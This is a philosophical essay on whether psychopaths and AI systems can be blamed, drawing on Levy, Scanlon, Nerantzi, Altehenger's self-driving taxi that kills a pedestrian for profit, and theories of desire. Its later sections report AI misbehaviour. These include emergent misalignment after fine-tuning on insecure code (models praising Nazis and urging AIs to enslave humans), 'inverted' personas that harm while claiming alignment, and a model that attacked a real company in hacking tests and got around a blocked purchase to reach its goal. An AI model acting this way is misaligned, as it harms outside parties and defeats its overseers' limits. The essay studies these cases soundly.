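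A small average difference might still hide a larger one in a particular kind of moral judgement. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening someone but hardly affected those about physically hurting someone. Its proposed explanation is that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. This agrees with Blair's (2005) view that psychopaths can work out what other people feel but don't respond to it emotionally in the normal way.

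It is also uncertain whether people with psychopathic traits misunderstand their society's standards or don't share them. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study in which some participants judged whether they personally found an action acceptable and others judged whether society would. The results suggest that both explanations are partly right.

Sinnott-Armstrong has also looked for moral attitudes that people can't fake. He and his colleagues gave prisoners a fast-paced task that measures whether a word such as "murder" automatically prompts a negative response. Such words prompted one in prisoners low in psychopathy. The effect was much weaker or absent in those high in psychopathy, although they responded normally to unpleasant things with no moral significance. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but don't appreciate them.

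Measuring automatic reactions to the word "murder" is a better test than asking a habitual liar for his opinions. But an automatic reaction is at most one sign of appreciation, since a judge who has tried murderers for thirty years may no longer react to the word and still appreciate why murder is wrong.

As a group, psychopaths seem to know roughly what other people know about right and wrong, but to feel less about it. Many philosophers have assumed a far greater deficit. Their arguments are more useful if we read them as being about what would follow if someone had no grasp of moral reasons. A language model might meet that condition, even if few people do.

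### The case against blaming psychopaths

The usual argument assumes that a responsible agent must be able to recognise moral reasons. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett argue that psychopaths know what society and the law prohibit but can't judge that an act is *morally* wrong, and so are not moral agents. In 2007 Levy argued that hurting someone seems no more wrong to a psychopath than double-parking, which greatly reduces the blame he deserves and may remove it altogether. Paul Litton adds that psychopaths have more general problems with rationality.

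The next step in the argument is that resentment and punishment are burdens, and it seems unfair to impose them on a man for ignoring reasons he could not see. Punishing a deaf child for ignoring spoken instructions would be unfair for the same reason.

This argument is much weaker if psychopaths understand morality fairly well. Levy's 2014 paper offers a different one, the *argument from content*, which is meant to work even if they do. He starts from the idea that our reactive attitudes should depend on an action's moral content, which comes from what the agent intends and from the facts she knows about and takes to be relevant. An action has the most content when the agent acts on a moral reason, less when she is aware of a moral reason but disregards it, and least when the reason doesn't register with her at all, even as something to ignore.

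Levy then imagines an anthropologist who has learned the rules of the people she lives among but doesn't think they bind her. If she breaks one, she isn't defying anything she regards as a moral reason. (Levy sets aside her wish not to upset her hosts, since a psychopath would have no such wish.) He thinks psychopaths are always in this position. Suppose a psychopath lives in a slave-owning society where people believe they have a duty to help catch runaways. We wouldn't condemn him for not helping. When he breaks a rule that really is moral, the situation is the same from his point of view, so Levy thinks his ignorance excuses him then too.

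The example of the runaways doesn't show this. A man who fails to hunt down a slave needs no excuse, because he has done nothing wrong. The two situations probably also look different from his point of view, since in one of them somebody may be screaming in front of him. Levy accepts that a psychopath may know he is causing distress and deliberately ignore it, but denies that he ignores it *as* a distinctively moral reason. But a schoolboy who torments a classmate rarely thinks about moral reasons either, and we blame him for ignoring the other boy's misery rather than a principle.

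Levy's other argument starts from the claim that killing a person is worse than killing most animals because it cuts short the person's plans and projects. Nobody can intend this kind of harm without understanding what it is to live with plans and projects. Some psychopaths may not understand this, because they are poor at *mental time travel*, the ability to relive one's own past and imagine one's own future. One prisoner told interviewers that he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of these jobs. Another said that he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. If he really sees little difference between harming a person and squashing a bug, he can intend to cause a person pain but not to ruin a life. Levy concludes that he deserves less condemnation than someone who can intend both.

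Levy's argument is weak where it links imagining one's own future to understanding someone else's. A man with severe amnesia may be unable to picture next Christmas and still know that his daughter hopes to be a doctor and that her death would end that hope. Levy also limits the argument to psychopaths who plan badly. Nerantzi compares AI with psychopaths who succeed in business, and they seem to manage long projects well enough.

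He also notes that the argument from content concerns only the part of morality that depends on causing distress, so a psychopath might still be open to some blame for, say, disloyalty. He adds that if the relevant abilities vary by degree, the strength of the excuse varies with them.

### The case for blaming them

T. M. Scanlon thinks that a psychopath's blindness to moral reasons doesn't excuse him. Suppose a man can't see why the fact that an action would injure you is a reason not to do it. He still judges that it isn't a reason, and you can object to that judgement. Talbert develops this idea by arguing that the psychopath is a rational adult who decides what to do, and that when he hurts you for his own convenience, he commits himself to the view that your injury doesn't matter. On this account, his lack of concern can hardly excuse him, because it is what we blame him for.

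The disagreement is over whether failing to see a reason amounts to rejecting it. A wasp that stings you gives your pain no weight, but you don't take the sting as an insult. Scanlon and Talbert can reply that a wasp makes no judgements about what counts as a reason. A harder case is a man who has never seen the point of music and talks through a concert. Bach is just noise to him, so his talking shows no contempt for Bach. But it does show contempt for the people around him if he knows they are trying to listen, even if he doesn't understand why the music matters to them. Most psychopaths know at least that their victims care about what is done to them, so Scanlon and Talbert have the stronger argument about real psychopaths.

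In one of Levy's more extreme examples, a rapist said that his victims were frightened but that he didn't really understand it, since he had been scared himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. He knew what they felt but misjudged how bad it was. That might partially excuse him if he had no way of finding out, but his victims were presumably doing all they could to tell him.

Heidi Maibom reaches the same verdict by a different argument. She accepts that psychopaths have little empathy but argues that there are other ways to reach a deep understanding of morality. A woman may feel nothing for the shareholders of a large insurance company and still see that defrauding them would be wrong, because she thinks people should keep their agreements. Maibom also holds that psychopaths are responsible if they know that there are norms against what they do and that breaking them brings sanctions.

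Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols argue that we blame people for breaking mere conventions, so we could blame psychopaths even if they saw all rules as conventions. But this argument would justify only a little blame. If a murderer understands murder only as well as most people understand queue-jumping, it would justify blaming him only as much as we blame a queue-jumper.

### Responsible in one sense but not another

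Some philosophers think psychopaths are responsible in one sense but not in another. In "The Trouble with Psychopaths" (2011), Gary Watson accepts that psychopaths can be malicious and that the malice is their own, so their cruelty is attributable to them. But he thinks they can't be accountable, because they can't recognise that other people have the standing to make demands of them. On Shoemaker's account, a psychopath's cruelty is likewise attributable to him because it reflects what he cares about, but accountability requires empathy with what matters to others, and someone who truly lacked it would not be a proper target for anger. Sinnott-Armstrong follows Shoemaker and adds that accountability is the sense of responsibility that matters for criminal punishment.

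Dana Nelkin describes the puzzle behind these verdicts in "Psychopaths, Incorrigible Racists, and the Faces of Responsibility" (2015). Some psychopaths enjoy other people's pain, which makes them seem as blameworthy as anyone could be, but they also have the kind of incapacities that normally excuse people.

A divided verdict fits how many people react, since they can think a man vile and also think it pointless to expect an apology from him. But it won't satisfy Talbert, who thinks attributability is the only kind of responsibility. He would say that once Watson has granted that the psychopath is malicious, we need no further grounds for blaming the psychopath.

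### Psychopaths in criminal law

Courts have mostly ignored the case for excusing psychopaths. American courts normally hold psychopaths criminally responsible, as Marshall and colleagues note. The traditional insanity defence asks whether a mental disorder prevented the defendant from knowing what he was doing or from knowing that it was wrong. It fits a man who attacks his neighbour believing he is fighting off a demon. Psychopaths don't have such delusions and usually know they are breaking the law. In England that knowledge defeats the defence, because an appeal court ruled in 1952 that "wrong" means legally wrong. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced the law in many American states, also excludes from its insanity defence any abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial behaviour.

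Other versions of the defence depend on whether the defendant could *appreciate* that his conduct was wrong, which in law means more than knowing it. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that his experiments give this vague word a clear meaning and that many psychopaths fail the test, at least for crimes such as murder. He would have courts find them not guilty by reason of insanity, or something similar, and confine them in secure institutions that specialise in managing and treating them. He expects this to protect guards and other prisoners, and to allow shorter sentences for less dangerous offenders.

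A psychopath might prefer to be blamed, because being exempted from blame is not always better for him. A prison sentence usually has a fixed end, whereas a man the state confines for treatment may have to stay until somebody decides he is safe.

### Nerantzi's comparison with AI

Journalists have often called AI systems psychopaths, and Nerantzi asks what the comparison would mean if we took it seriously. She writes that psychopaths and AI systems both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, but can still work out how to achieve their goals. She calls them "amoral calculators" and likens them to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and selfish agent of economic theory.

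A psychopath is a conscious human being whose emotions are impaired, while an AI system, in Nerantzi's view, has no feelings to impair. But both can imitate the emotions they lack. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convict with a diagnosis of psychopathy, who wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". This description also fits how a language model learns about emotions, except perhaps for the imagination.

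Most writers on the subject say that AI systems are neither morally nor criminally responsible, and many give the lack of moral emotions as one reason. Nerantzi's main claim is that, to be consistent, anyone who accepts this reason should apply it to psychopaths too, and so has grounds for wanting a broader insanity defence. Conversely, people who are content for courts to convict psychopaths can't exempt an AI system only because it lacks moral emotions. They may have other grounds, for example that it can't suffer, and Nerantzi says that meeting the psychopath's standard wouldn't be enough to make a machine responsible. She doesn't say which way the inconsistency should be resolved.

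The claim is true but limited, and there are ways to avoid its conclusion. The evidence suggests that psychopaths have moral emotions, though weaker ones than other people. Someone could therefore argue that responsibility requires some capacity for guilt or compassion, which would make most psychopaths responsible but exempt every machine. Nerantzi does mention research that links callousness in psychopaths to a higher tolerance of pain, which would make psychopaths and machines more alike, but people who tolerate pain well still feel it.

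She also suggests that each side is committed to a wider view of responsibility. Those who exempt psychopaths and AI look for inner properties such as emotions, while those who would hold both responsible go by behaviour and what is socially useful. This describes some legal theorists well, but not Scanlon or Talbert, who blame the psychopath for a judgement he makes. A judgement is as much an inner property as an emotion, so they could consistently blame psychopaths and exempt a machine on the grounds that it makes no judgements.

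### Where language models differ from psychopaths

Nerantzi has in mind an AI system that chooses whatever action will best achieve a given goal. If its goal is to win at chess, it may blackmail its opponent. Developers don't build language models quite this way, since pre-training gives a model generous characters to imitate as well as ruthless ones. Reinforcement learning does push models towards achieving goals, and Mythos 5's attack on a real company resembled the chess player's blackmail. But people expect a psychopath to be cold towards his colleagues and his wife as well as his victims, and the evidence that Mythos 5 is reckless comes only from hacking tests.

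Fluency about morality is a less important difference than it seems, because many psychopaths also talk well about right and wrong. Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of psychopathy, thought that they could repeat the words without realising that they didn't understand them. Levy's distinction between moral knowledge and knowledge of how people use moral language is even more relevant to a language model, whose basic training is to predict what people will write. A model could do perfectly on the moral/conventional task without showing that it understands morality, because its training text almost certainly includes many remarks about hitting and stealing, and probably descriptions of the task and its correct answers.

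Turiel's question would be more revealing if researchers applied it to what a model does. Claude Opus 4.7 held back when it was told it had no permission, but its restraint may depend on authority, as a child's objection to wearing pyjamas at school does. Researchers could test this by having the operator permit an action that would hurt an outsider. If the model still held back, and did so more often when the harm was greater, that would be some evidence that it treats harm as a reason in its own right. The permission would have to come from someone other than the victim, because a victim's consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable. As Levy notes, boxers agree to be punched, and a company that invites hackers to attack its systems is not wronged when they do.

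The comparison is also imperfect when it comes to indifference. Nerantzi's calculating psychopath would leave you alone if he had nothing to gain by hurting you. Some fine-tuned models say that AIs ought to enslave humans, which sounds more like malice. Malice would be harder to excuse on Levy's account, because someone who wants you to suffer has at least noticed that your suffering matters to you. But the words may come from a villainous persona that fine-tuning has brought out, so they are weaker evidence of ill will than the same words from a person. Watson, however, thinks that real psychopaths can be malicious too.

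Developers can also retrain a model far more easily than anyone can treat a psychopath. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* reports that intensive and prolonged treatment can reduce psychopathic behaviour and reoffending. Sinnott-Armstrong mentions programmes developed by Michael Caldwell that show some promise in reducing harm but don't cure anyone. By contrast, brief retraining can remove most of a fine-tuned model's visible misalignment.

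Being easy to correct doesn't make an agent less responsible for what it has already done. If somebody invented a pill for psychopathy tomorrow, it would have no bearing on whether a psychopath was to blame for a murder he committed last year. But it would change what we should do with him now, because the main reason for locking him up is that nobody knows how to make him safe.

The argument from fairness is the hardest to transfer to machines. Those who would excuse psychopaths think it's wrong to make someone suffer for ignoring reasons they couldn't see. If a language model can't suffer and has no interests of its own, blaming it doesn't burden it and so can't be unfair to it. Anyone who wants to exempt it needs a different argument, such as that it can't understand what people demand of it, or that its indifference to people isn't a judgement.

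## Can a model be blameworthy for what it fails to care about?

A machine that makes no judgements about people might still be open to blame, because we often blame people for not caring. We blame a man who forgets his wife's operation because he was watching snooker, even though he hasn't judged that her health is unimportant. Altehenger and colleagues start from this kind of blame, and theirs is probably the best positive case that AI systems can be blameworthy. They mean blameworthy only in the attributability sense, and they don't claim that anyone should resent or punish a machine.

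### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that speed makes money and that obeying traffic rules usually helps, though breaking them can pay when nobody is watching. One night, he sees a man lying in a long, narrow lane. He can't drive round him, and stopping or turning back would take time. It is dark and the passengers are deep in conversation, so nobody will find out, and Travis runs the man over.

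Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal is also profit. It has learned the same things about traffic rules and monitors its passengers and the road. It detects a man in the same lane, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to achieve its goal, and does so.

Most people would call Travis ruthless and disapprove of what he did. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's act has the same explanation, so anyone who blames only Travis has to find a relevant difference. The obvious candidate is that "he didn't care" is literally true of Travis but only a metaphor when said of Tesber. Most of their argument aims to show that it is literally true of both. (Tesber's designers may be blameworthy as well.)

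### Good will as desire

The theory of caring comes from Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their view, to care about something is to desire it *intrinsically*, and not merely as a way of getting something else. A man who wants money only for his daughter's school fees doesn't intrinsically desire money. An agent is blameworthy for an act if it is explained by an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. The right or good can be complete (whatever we should pursue according to the correct moral theory) or partial (such as relieving suffering or not killing people). The explanation must also show why the act made sense given what the agent wanted.

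Tesber wants profit and has no desire to avoid killing people, so running the man over makes sense for it. It is therefore blameworthy for lacking that desire, even though it doesn't want anyone dead. A combat drone whose only desire was to kill would be blameworthy for wanting to kill.

The theory judges people by the desire behind an act, regardless of what they believe about the act. A review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with Huckleberry Finn, who protects the runaway slave Jim although he believes that Jim is someone's property. If Huck acts from a desire that everybody be treated with respect, he shows good will, and his belief about property doesn't count against him. If he only wants never to hand over a friend, he deserves no praise, because the same desire would lead him to protect a friend who was planning something dreadful.

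The reviewer thinks addiction is a problem for the theory. An addict who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine seems a little less bad than someone who does it to watch a football match. But the addict's desire may be stronger, which on this theory should make him worse. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that addicts act more from habit than from desire, and that cravings make the desire seem stronger than it is. The reviewer isn't convinced, and asks whether cruelty becomes more excusable once it is habitual. So the principle is disputed even for humans, and Altehenger and colleagues assume it without fully defending it.

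### Can a machine want anything?

Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of desire.

| Theory | What a desire is | Does Tesber have any? |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | A disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about | Yes |
| Teleofunctionalist | A state whose function is to cause such actions | Yes, if design or learning can give a state a function |
| Reward | A learning system's tendency to give a positive signal when one represents something as having happened | Yes, if Tesber learns by reinforcement |
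| Phenomenological | A disposition to have feelings, such as pleasure at getting something | Unknown |

Someone might object to the functionalist verdict by saying that Tesber has no beliefs, because a believer must be able to express its beliefs in speech. Altehenger and colleagues reply that babies, most animals and adults who have lost their language through brain damage would then have no desires either, which is clearly false. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies a similar theory to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, an agent desires something if it tends to do whatever would help bring that thing about if its beliefs were correct. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that nearly every theory of belief and desire it considers allows such agents to have both.

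Teleofunctionalists usually explain functions by evolution. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because that is why natural selection preserved them. Altehenger and colleagues think an engineer's intentions can explain a machine's functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that training is a kind of selection, because it favours weights that reduce the model's errors. This is plausible, but in pre-training those are errors in predicting text. A state selected for predicting text doesn't obviously have the function of bringing anything about in the world.

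Altehenger and colleagues explain the reward theory with a dancing lesson. Louis steps back at the right moment and Ella smiles at him. Her smile sets off a learning signal that makes him more likely to step back next time. On the reward theory, Louis wants people to smile at him *because* his learning system responds to smiles this way. A program that learns to play a computer game from a human player's feedback has a similar system, so it would want positive feedback.

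Arpaly and Schroeder hold the reward theory, which fits a finished language model worst of the three functional theories. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so nothing it represents produces a learning signal. Even in reinforcement learning, the score usually comes from a person or a separate program. The model might therefore have desires during training, at most, and none when it does any harm. The reviewer suspects that some human desires come from judgements about what would be best and not from the reward system. If so, a model might have desires of that kind too. But Arpaly and Schroeder also call desires states of the brain that affect feeling, attention and learning as well as action, which, read strictly, might exclude every machine.

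On the phenomenological theory, Altehenger and colleagues say only that nobody knows which physical properties feelings depend on, so Tesber might have feelings. This isn't enough for their conclusion, because Tesber is blameworthy only if it actually has desires. They also reject Véliz's view that a system without feelings can't have desires or a quality of will, but they don't argue against it in detail.

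Their case therefore depends on the functionalist theories. Keshet would reject even those, since he thinks a machine's states are about something only because people interpret them that way. By contrast, *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists several arguments for crediting AI systems with mental states. Simonelli, for example, defends a theory on which a system could understand concepts without being sentient, and Beckmann and Queloz argue that discoveries about models' inner workings rule out the view that models only imitate patterns in language. Both arguments concern understanding, though, and a system could understand a great deal without wanting anything.

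### Explaining an act by what was missing

Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people. It would have stopped if it had a strong enough one, but this doesn't yet show that the lack of the desire explains the killing. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of a farmer whose crops fail. The crops would have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would explain the failure by the absence of aliens. The absence of rain does explain it, because it could easily have rained.

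Something's absence explains an event only if there are nearby possible worlds (ways things could easily have gone) in which the thing is present and makes a difference. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber's lack of a desire to avoid killing people meets this condition, because a programmer could easily have given it that desire, or it could have learned it, and then it would have stopped.

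They describe the test as necessary but don't say what else an explanation by absence needs. Suppose the taxi could easily have had a softer bumper, which would also have saved the man. The lack of one would then explain his death as well, but it wouldn't show anything bad about Tesber's character. So the test can't replace the claim that Tesber literally has desires.

### Toddlers, rattlesnakes and psychopaths

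Small children, dogs and rattlesnakes also have desires, and they seem to have no desire for what is morally right. If that were enough to make them blameworthy, far too many creatures would be. Altehenger and colleagues answer that biology prevents a toddler or a dog from having a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people. Toddlers and dogs don't have that desire in any nearby possible world, so its absence doesn't explain what they do. Altehenger and colleagues add that it would be no disaster if this answer failed, because blameworthiness in their sense doesn't justify punishing anyone.

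The answer makes it hard to blame some psychopaths. Suppose Travis was born without any capacity for concern, and no upbringing could have given him one. Then there is no nearby world in which he cares about the man in the road, so his lack of concern no longer explains the killing. Wanting profit isn't wanting something wrong, so the principle gives no other ground for blaming him. Yet Altehenger and colleagues rely on philosophers who hold that psychopaths are blameworthy in this sense. They could reply that Travis's brain might easily have developed differently. But a toddler's brain will develop differently within a few years, so they would need to explain why the possibility of the toddler caring is more remote.

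*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) gives a simpler reason to exempt animals. It holds that many of them have free will but largely lack moral cognition, which moral responsibility also requires. This seems to better explain why nobody blames a rattlesnake. But it would exempt Tesber too, since nothing in the story suggests that Tesber can think about right and wrong. A language model more plausibly has moral cognition than Tesber does, because it can at least identify the moral features of a case.

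### Is disapproval without resentment still blame?

Many people will find it absurd to blame a taxi, and some will conclude that one of the premises must be false. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a false premise would be interesting in itself, since it would refute either a respected account of responsibility or some very influential theories of desire. They also think the conclusion is milder than it sounds, because it means only that we can fittingly judge Tesber to be ruthless and disapprove of what it did.

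This makes the conclusion easier to accept, but it may no longer be about blame. They defend the word "blame" with an example adapted from Miranda Fricker, in which two people discuss a coming strike in France. One says the lorry drivers are at fault for being greedy, and the other says the management is at fault for being stingy. Each is clearly blaming somebody, though neither needs to be angry.

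The example shows that blame can be calm. But the drivers and managers could hear and dispute the criticism, and the speakers assume this. A woman who calls her neighbour's dog vicious also thinks badly of the dog and disapproves of its biting, but she blames the neighbour. If Tesber can't answer criticism, our opinion of it is more like her opinion of the dog.

Still, "ruthless" means more than "dangerous". A taxi with failed brakes is dangerous, whereas Tesber could have stopped but put profit first. Judging it for this is a moral evaluation of its priorities, and "evaluation" seems a better word than "blame". Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that such a response can serve some of the functions of blame, such as protest, but that doesn't show that the machine deserves blame.

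Fleig-Goldstein thinks an AI system can be accountable if it is strongly enough committed to the relevant norms. Tesber has no commitment to the norm against killing, so on this view it would not be accountable for killing, though Altehenger and colleagues would blame it because it doesn't care. Together, the two positions imply that the most ruthless machine would be the easiest to condemn even though it would be the hardest to hold accountable. They are compatible because attributability and accountability are different kinds of responsibility.

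### What does a misaligned model want?

Tesber is imaginary, so Altehenger and colleagues can stipulate what it wants, but researchers have to investigate what a real model wants. After fine-tuning on insecure code, a version of GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It might be indifferent to people or it might want to harm them, and only wanting to harm them would be ill will.

Indifference could explain why the fine-tuned model gives users code with security holes, but not why it says that AIs should enslave humans. Tesber would never leave its route to hit a pedestrian, because that would waste time, and the fine-tuned model likewise gains nothing by proposing slavery.

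A desire for harm would explain the remarks about slavery, but it doesn't fit the models' other behavior. On the functionalist theory, an agent that wanted people harmed would look for harmful options in many kinds of situations and try another method when one failed. But the fine-tuned models give acceptable answers most of the time and usually refuse openly harmful requests, and similar models change their answers because of a few stray characters. A stronger concern for people could outweigh a weak desire to harm them, but stray characters wouldn't change the strength of either.

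Arpaly and Schroeder's distinction between habit and desire may fit these models better. Thousands of bad examples could give a model a habit of answering badly, which then spreads to other subjects. The reviewer's point about habitual cruelty doesn't count against this. We blame a habitually cruel man because we assume that he wanted to hurt people when he formed the habit, and perhaps still does. We have no similar reason to think the model ever wanted to hurt anyone.

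Researchers made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned by strengthening its "toxic persona" feature, but this doesn't show that the feature is a desire. Changing a representation that is more like a belief can also change what a model does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. The "toxic persona" feature could still be a desire even though researchers can turn it up and down, since physical changes can also strengthen or weaken human desires. Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system and can leave people with little motivation, and some of the drugs for it make a few patients gamble compulsively.

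The toxic persona feature seems to represent a kind of speaker. A novelist who concentrates on her villain will write crueller dialogue without wanting anyone hurt. Wang and colleagues found that the original o3-mini often mentioned its role as ChatGPT while reasoning, whereas versions rewarded for wrong answers sometimes named another character, such as "AntiGPT", which also suggests a change of role. To show that the feature worked as a desire, researchers would need to strengthen it and see whether the model pursued harm by different means as its information changed, which counting harmful answers doesn't test.

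Some misaligned models do harm while describing themselves as aligned, as the insecure-code version of Qwen did. Weckauff and colleagues call these *inverted* personas. If Huck can have good will while believing that he is doing wrong, a model could in principle have ill will while calling itself good. Its self-description would then be weak evidence of what it cares about.

The versions of Qwen that called themselves misaligned recognised between 88% and 99% of their own harmful answers, but did no better than chance with harmless ones. This doesn't establish that these models approve of harm and the inverted ones don't, because most of the inverted versions did at least as much harm. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues also found that the patterns of internal activity associated with harmful behaviour and with self-assessment were nearly independent in every model. A hypocrite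 calls himself kind to get something he wants, but nothing so far suggests that an inverted model's self-description or harmful answers serve any purpose. It may therefore not care about anything in the sense the theory needs.

Claude Mythos 5 is much more like Tesber. When it couldn't buy a phone number, it found another way to register an email address, and such persistence is what functionalists mean by a desire. It wanted to finish the task, and the possibility of harming a real company seldom stopped it. More restrained versions are also a nearby possibility, since two newer models were far less willing to take severely harmful actions in the same reconstructed test. Arpaly's earlier theory supports the charge of indifference even more directly. According to a review of *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that theory defines good will as responsiveness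 to moral reasons, and someone who fails to respond to them shows indifference or ill will.

If functionalists are right about desire, it may be literally true that Mythos 5 didn't care enough about the people it might harm. But that lack of concern may not explain why it behaved differently from the newer models. They may hold back because they care more about the people affected, or only because they pay more attention to the limits of the test.

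### Unequal concern for different groups

In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2023) argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups relative to one another, not on the outcomes for each group. They judge an algorithm's concern for people by how it treats possible errors. Differences in concern show up as differences in the *decision threshold*, the probability at which the algorithm acts.

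Suppose an algorithm advises a court whether to detain people before trial. For each person, it estimates the probability *p* of a serious crime if the court releases them. Let *r* be the harm it assigns to releasing someone who then commits such a crime, and *d* the harm it assigns to detaining someone harmless. It recommends detention when the expected harm of release, *p* × *r*, is greater than the expected harm of detention, (1 − *p*) × *d*. This happens when *p* is greater than *d* / (*d* + *r*). If the two errors count equally, the threshold is 50%. If, for one group only, detaining a harmless person counts a third as much as releasing a dangerous one, the threshold for that group falls to 25%, and the algorithm will recommend detaining its members on much weaker evidence.

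Babic and Johnson King treat resentment and indignation as responses to a lack of good will, and Altehenger and colleagues read them as holding that these responses can be appropriate towards an algorithm. These responses are stronger than disapproval but have a weaker basis, since Babic and Johnson King don't think Arpaly and Schroeder's theory applies to such algorithms and credit the algorithms only with tendencies to treat some things as mattering. An airport metal detector also has a threshold, but the concern for safety belongs to the staff, who set it to sound at small amounts of metal because missing a knife is worse than searching a harmless passenger. If officials chose the thresholds for the court's algorithm, the people detained should resent the officials. If the algorithm learned the thresholds from data, the disregard is harder to trace to anyone, but the algorithm still can't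 understand a demand for better treatment.

Researchers could measure how likely an injury has to be before a model stops a task, which would be useful evidence of how much weight the model gives to the injury. Suppose an agent can either stop, and certainly fail at a routine task, or continue, with a 50% chance of injuring someone. If it continues, it is treating the injury as at most twice as bad as failing the task. If Mythos 5 stopped at the same probability for a minor injury as for a fatal one, the case that it is indifferent to harm would be much stronger.

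## Is a trained-in disposition the model's own?

Suppose Claude Mythos 5 was indifferent to the company it attacked. It didn't choose to be, since the indifference came from training that other people ran. If a man's sister drugs his tea and he then shouts at his guests, they learn little about him from the shouting, and perhaps we learn just as little about a model from a trained-in disposition. It is also unclear what "Mythos 5" refers to. The man is still there the next morning to apologize, but the run that attacked the company is over, and other runs continue under the same name. Before we can call the indifference Mythos 5's own, we need to know whether its origin in training matters and what the indifference belongs to.

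### Engineered goals

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot wouldn't be responsible even if it were conscious, had emotions and could criticise its own values, because other people designed its character. Most other arguments against machine responsibility point to a missing capacity, such as emotion, which engineers can always promise to add to the next version. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by assuming the robot already has such capacities. They repeat the argument in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) and add that a robot can't bear even a share of the responsibility as part of a team of people and machines.

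They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann loves philosophy and works at it twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought hard about how to live and prefers a more varied life. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now works just as hard, enjoys it, and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, though their minds are alike in every relevant way. Beth's new values are *compelled*, meaning roughly that she can't get rid of them and didn't arrange to have them.

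Hakli and Mäkelä say the same of a robot's basic goals. Learning doesn't change this, because a robot needs some goal, such as a reward to maximise, before it has any motive to learn.

This fits a robot that carries its reward function with it. A finished language model doesn't carry one, since the program that scored its attempts belongs to the training process. But a released model normally can't change its own weights, so it can't get rid of its tendencies either.

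However, the definition also seems to fit people. Many mothers couldn't stop loving their children if they tried, and they never arranged to love them. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of cause matters, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than like genes and upbringing. But they also say that the cause needn't be an agent, which makes it hard to see why evolution doesn't count as the same kind of cause.

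Their best contrast is with a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and after some years rejects killing and campaigns for peace. They doubt that a robot could change like this. If one could, its goals wouldn't be compelled on Mele's definition, no matter who designed it. The objection then applies only to robots that can't revise their goals, and engineers could again promise to fix that.

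### Manipulated people

Philosophers mostly use cases like Beth's to argue about determinism. The best-known series comes from Derk Pereboom, who describes four versions of Professor Plum, each of whom kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to end in murder.
- Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to weigh reasons selfishly, and then leave him alone.
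- Plum's family and community train him rigorously to be selfish.
- Plum grows up normally in a world where determinism is true.

As Mickelson explains in *The Routledge Companion to Free Will* (2017), Pereboom designs the first Plum to meet the conditions that other philosophers have proposed for acting freely, including moderate responsiveness to reasons. Most people still don't hold this Plum responsible. Each later version removes something that might explain that judgment, such as the scientists' intervention just before Plum deliberates, and Pereboom argues that the judgment shouldn't change. He concludes that the normal Plum isn't responsible, and that we aren't either if determinism is true.

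Hakli and Mäkelä can't use that conclusion, because they want to exempt robots and keep people responsible. They need a difference between the programmed Plum, who most resembles a robot, and the normal one. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), call replies that find such a difference soft-line replies. Some locate it in the manipulator's part in the act, and others in the way the manipulation bypassed the victim's capacities. Hard-line replies accept that the manipulated agent is responsible. Michael McKenna takes a milder hard line that starts with the normal Plum. McKenna argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the normal Plum is responsible, and that if the versions don't differ in any relevant way, she should be just as undecided about the Plum with the button.

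Mele's *zygote argument* makes a soft line harder to defend. A goddess called Diana knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the world. She creates a zygote in a woman named Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up like anyone else, so nobody has bypassed any of his capacities. Many people still feel that he isn't responsible for doing what Diana planned. Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, replies that the intentions of whoever created Ernie are irrelevant. If two ordinary parents had conceived him hoping that he would one day do exactly this, their hope would not affect whether he was responsible.

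A newly trained assistant is like Ernie or the programmed Plum, since there was no earlier assistant for anyone to manipulate. But its developers lack Diana's foresight. Researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code were surprised when the models praised Nazis. If Ernie is excused because he carries out somebody's plan, that excuse doesn't apply to these models.

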